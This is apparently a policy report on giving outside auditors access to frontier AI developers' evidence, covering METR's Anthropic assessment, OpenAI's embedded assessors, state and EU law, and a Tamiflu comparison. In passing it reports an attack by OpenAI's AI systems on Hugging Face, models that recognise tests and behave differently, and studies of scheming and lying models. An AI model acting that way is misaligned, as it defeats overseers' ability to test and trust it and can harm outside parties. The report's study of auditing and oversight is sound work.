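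On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, starting in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

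METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but readers could not see most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted it to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

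METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

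The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

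METR has been able to publish more in other investigations, such as its report on an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. She wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that a careful reader could interpret the report's findings about as well as she could. But the report did not include METR's prompts or code, so outsiders could not repeat its analysis exactly.

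### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) set out much of what OpenAI had agreed to provide, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published its own terms. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

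| Assessor | Subject | Evidence or access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records |
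| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The internal workings of models |

The assessors have different amounts of time and different audiences. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would work for four months, while Transluce has six weeks from early December. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

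OpenAI may ask for redactions and delays in publication. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Staff interviews have stricter rules. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This requirement could discourage employees from raising concerns privately.

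Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another restriction. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models, so the public report would omit any serious problem in one of them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's executives will see them.

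OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

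### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI entered these arrangements voluntarily. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither that pledge nor the main AI safety laws give outsiders a general right to inspect evaluation records.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on publication and reporting. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York law takes effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Outsiders can read in a framework what a company has promised to do, but checking whether it did so may require test records that the company does not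 have to publish.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors' role will not depend on a developer's goodwill, but other researchers will still have no right to the records.

The European Union's AI Act gives stronger powers to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The office can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. If the documents are not enough to show whether a company has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and request access to it, including the source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but outsiders cannot demand access themselves,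 and the Act's confidentiality rules restrict what the appointed experts may publish.

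## Does the Tamiflu case show that AI auditors need the underlying evidence?

The Tamiflu case shows that outsiders may need a company's complete account of its tests to discover that an accurate total is misleading. It is weaker evidence that they also need the raw data, and it does not show that AI companies should publish everything.

### Who has made the comparison

No published work on AI appears to argue from the Tamiflu case to AI auditing, so the argument in this section is a reconstruction. Writers on AI policy have compared AI with medicines, mainly to discuss how governments approve new products. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) and Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) both consider how far the FDA's approach would suit AI. A blog post, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, recommends drug development as a model for detecting and managing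 harmful events, but not for preventing deliberate abuse.

The most detailed proposal for AI audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), draws its lessons from food and product safety, aviation, security testing and financial auditing. It mentions drug approval only in passing, as an example of a rule made mandatory after a disaster, in this case a medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937. The Tamiflu dispute concerned a later stage, when regulators had already approved the drug and outsiders could not check the evidence for one of its claimed benefits.

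### The argument and an AI example

The argument has four premises:

1. A summary can mislead even if all its numbers are correct, because their meaning depends on definitions and choices that it leaves out.
2. Outsiders can discover this only if they see the records of those definitions and choices.
3. They must be free to publish what they find.
4. The benefits of giving them access outweigh the costs.

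The pneumonia forms are the best medical example of the first two. A pass rate on an AI test could hide a similar problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gives a model 200 attempts at hacking tasks and reports that it succeeded in 10% of them. The developer has promised stronger safeguards if the rate reaches 20%.

The records show that the failures under the scoring rule included 60 attempts in which a software tool crashed and another 15 in which the model broke into the target system but gave its answer in the wrong format.

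| Way of counting (invented numbers) | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's rule | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Leaving out the crashes | 20 | 140 | 14% |
| Leaving out the crashes and accepting badly formatted answers | 35 | 140 | 25% |

The reported 10% is correct under the developer's rule, but the last count is above the threshold. An auditor would notice the problem from the scoring rule alone, but would also need the records of the failed attempts to find out how much it mattered.

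The auditor would still have to choose between the counts. If the tool crashed mostly on the hardest tasks, leaving out those attempts would make the model look more capable than it is. The best solution would be to fix the tool and repeat the attempts, which was not possible with Roche's trials.

### Accurate totals in AI testing

There is good evidence that AI test scores can mislead in this way. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argued that average scores conceal faulty questions, shortcuts and contamination (when a model has seen the test questions during training). They compared older models' results on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, with newer models' results on MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder. The newer models scored markedly higher, but no one could tell from the averages alone whether the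 models had improved or had already seen some of the questions.

Undefined terms cause similar problems. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Anthropic reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of two old models, Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term. A model that still refuses many dangerous requests will get a low score whether or not it has the relevant knowledge, so readers need the definition to interpret the result.

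### What outsiders can learn by testing the model

The second premise is harder to defend for AI than for Tamiflu. A new drug trial would have been slow and expensive, and would not have shown how staff recorded pneumonia in the earlier trials. But anyone with access to an AI model can test it again, often within hours.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that auditors should at least have black-box access, which lets them send a model any input and see its output. They compared this to crash-testing a car. Black-box tests examine the actual model, whereas the same training data or methods could produce many models that behave differently. Auditors can also use one test on several companies' systems without learning their trade secrets. But Cen and Alur acknowledged that black-box tests cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed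 good practice.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, emphasised what such tests miss. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a rare failure can escape notice. They recommended two additional types of access:

- White-box access lets auditors examine and modify the model's internal workings. They can use it to search for failures more efficiently, or to retrain the model and see whether dangerous abilities return.
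- "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and tested the model, including its methods, documentation, training data and internal test results.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur called black-box access a minimum and said auditors often need more. Access to the full Tamiflu reports was most like outside-the-box access. The case therefore supports giving auditors a developer's test records, but has little bearing on whether auditors should see the model's internal workings.

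One of Cen and Alur's arguments has weakened since 2024. They wrote that people may change their behaviour during an audit, whereas a black-box test faithfully shows how an AI system would behave in practice. But Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warned that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. Repeating a test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research also argued that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

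Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors benefit from deeper access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model the networks could see, how many queries they could make and how large the networks were. Detection scores in their experiments run from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

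- **Fairness:** The task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was fairly large.
- **Manipulated answers:** The auditor had to detect when a developer passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors who saw only the final answer scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Their scores rose as they saw more of the model's internal workings.
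- **Lies by language models:** Auditors with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than those with 3,000 transcripts and no internal view, who scored 0.90. With the most data and full access, the average was 0.99 on familiar types of lie but only 0.67 on new ones.

The experiment on manipulated answers most resembles the Tamiflu problem, because the auditor had to judge whether a company's report was reliable. But it used small artificial models and did not test whether documents or logs would have helped. The experiments are good evidence that the access auditors need depends on what they are trying to find out.

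Reviewers can also find weak reasoning, though not wrong figures, in a detailed public document without seeing the underlying records. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was incapable of scheming against its developers. They found substantive new concerns that affected how far the argument applied.

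### Complete reports or raw data

Roche wrote the study reports, so the reviewers were still relying on the company's account. The UCSF Industry Documents Library, which holds a sample of the documents in its *Cochrane Review* collection, describes such reports as "comprehensive, integrated summaries". The case is therefore a better precedent for access to complete reports than for access to raw data.

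A complete report can include some raw data, so the distinction is not absolute. Heneghan and Jefferson recalled that the one complete oseltamivir report they had in late 2011 was 8,545 pages long and listed data on individual participants.

The closest AI equivalent would be a full internal report on each safety test, with the tasks, the scoring rule, any changes to the plan and a count of failed runs. Such a report would have exposed the problem in the hacking example if the developer had recorded the crashes accurately. An auditor who doubted the count would need the transcripts. Providing them is easier to justify in AI than in medicine because, as Jiang and colleagues pointed out, every test run already generates detailed records, which developers routinely discard after computing the average.

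### Freedom to publish and the choice of audience

The Cochrane reviewers refused Roche's confidentiality agreement because it would have stopped them from showing readers their evidence. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories made a similar demand of AI companies. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

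The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell short of this. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers still published useful findings, so restricted access can be worthwhile. But readers need to know the restrictions to judge what the investigators might have missed.

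People disagree more about who should see the evidence. The Cochrane reviewers wanted the full reports to be public. In the BMJ statement that Medical Xpress published, they argued that European authorities saw no reason to withhold anonymised clinical data once a drug was licensed, and that Roche should meet at least this standard.

Brundage and colleagues proposed confidential access for AI auditors instead. The company's board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes about redactions. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors would draw unfavourable conclusions.

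They also defined four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level lasts a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the next level, auditors work for months, mainly from direct evidence, and should be able to detect a company that reports only its most favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommended this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and estimated that each audit might cost $1 million or more.

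Jiang and colleagues' proposal is closer to the Cochrane approach. They want developers to release each test question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score whenever legal and ethical. To show that this is practical, they built a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

| Proposal | Who sees the detailed evidence | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
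| The Cochrane reviewers' demand | Everyone | The company's methods and analysis |
| Jiang and colleagues | Everyone | Individual questions, answers and scores |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors, with full reports for boards and some regulators | The auditor's published reasoning and conclusions |

The Tamiflu case shows a weakness in relying on one confidential auditor. The Cochrane team and Dobson's team reached different conclusions about the drug, and because both published their methods, readers could see that the teams had counted different patients. If just one team had reviewed the evidence, in private, readers would have had a single verdict and no sign that it depended on a disputed choice about which patients to count. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories suggested that companies admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to explain where they disagree, which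 would partly address this weakness.

Publishing a finding does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Other US agencies, for example, kept contradicting the FDA's label for Tamiflu. Audits may have more influence if an important decision depends on them. Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments require an audit before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. A similar rule might have made health departments examine the evidence on complications before they stockpiled Tamiflu.

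### Hazards, trade secrets and safeguards

AI companies have stronger grounds for secrecy than Roche had, because the record of an AI model answering questions about biological weapons might help someone cause serious harm. A report on an influenza trial contains private information about patients but is unlikely to help anyone do that. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), an industry proposal on sharing the results of biological safety tests, stated that more disclosure can increase trust and help other researchers repeat a study, but also carries risks.

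Publishing an AI test can also ruin it, because a developer can train its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A completed drug trial, by contrast, stays valid when its protocol becomes public. Jiang and colleagues considered this problem manageable compared with the harm of relying on unreliable scores, and noted that item-level data can help researchers identify contaminated questions. That is a good reason to release the results of tests that are already public, but a weaker reason to release a private test that an auditor hopes to use again.

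The trade-secrets objection is closer to Roche's. Anthropic gave details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Theft is another concern, because someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Goyal and colleagues noted that even ordinary query access carries some risk, since outsiders can use it to extract training data or copy a model's abilities.

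These objections apply more strongly to some evidence than to other evidence. A scoring rule, a definition of "low-refusal" or a count of crashed runs will rarely help an attacker or a competitor. The Cochrane reviewers made the same point about Roche's protocols and analysis plans. AI developers could routinely publish such details about their evaluations and limit access to dangerous answers, unused test questions and model weights.

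For the more sensitive material, there are several ways to give auditors access without making it public:

- **Redaction:** Companies can remove dangerous or confidential details from the published report while auditors see the full version and judge whether the cuts are reasonable. The EMA's release of lightly redacted Tamiflu reports is a precedent.
- **Staged access:** Auditors can start with queries and documents, and ask for more only if a question requires it. Goyal and colleagues suggested that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internal workings could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead, though this would not have helped auditors detect manipulated answers from the final answers alone.
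- **Controlled environments:** Auditors can work at the company's offices or run their analyses on its servers without copying the model. Casper and colleagues pointed to international nuclear inspectors as a precedent for on-site work. They also argued that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.
- **Mutual-privacy methods:** Secure hardware can run an auditor's private test on a company's private model without revealing either to the other side. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues reported that it had worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.

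Companies can use the first three already, so secrecy is a better argument against publishing everything than against giving auditors access.

### The problem of speed

Roche took almost four years to deliver the full reports it had promised. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Roche Agree to Release All Trial Data on Tamiflu Drug* (2013), Síle Lane of the campaign group Sense about Science said that it should not have taken "years of persistence and publicity". The reports were still useful when they arrived, because doctors were prescribing the same drug and governments were still stockpiling it.

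A similar delay would be much more damaging in AI, where developers replace their models within months. Brundage and colleagues warned that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They proposed that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, investigate major releases and incidents as they happen, and continuously monitor how deployed models behave.

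This would require companies to agree to access before running their tests, instead of negotiating it after someone questions the results. Records of older models would still have some value, because if a developer uses the same scoring rule for its next model, a fault that auditors find in the old results may affect the new ones too.
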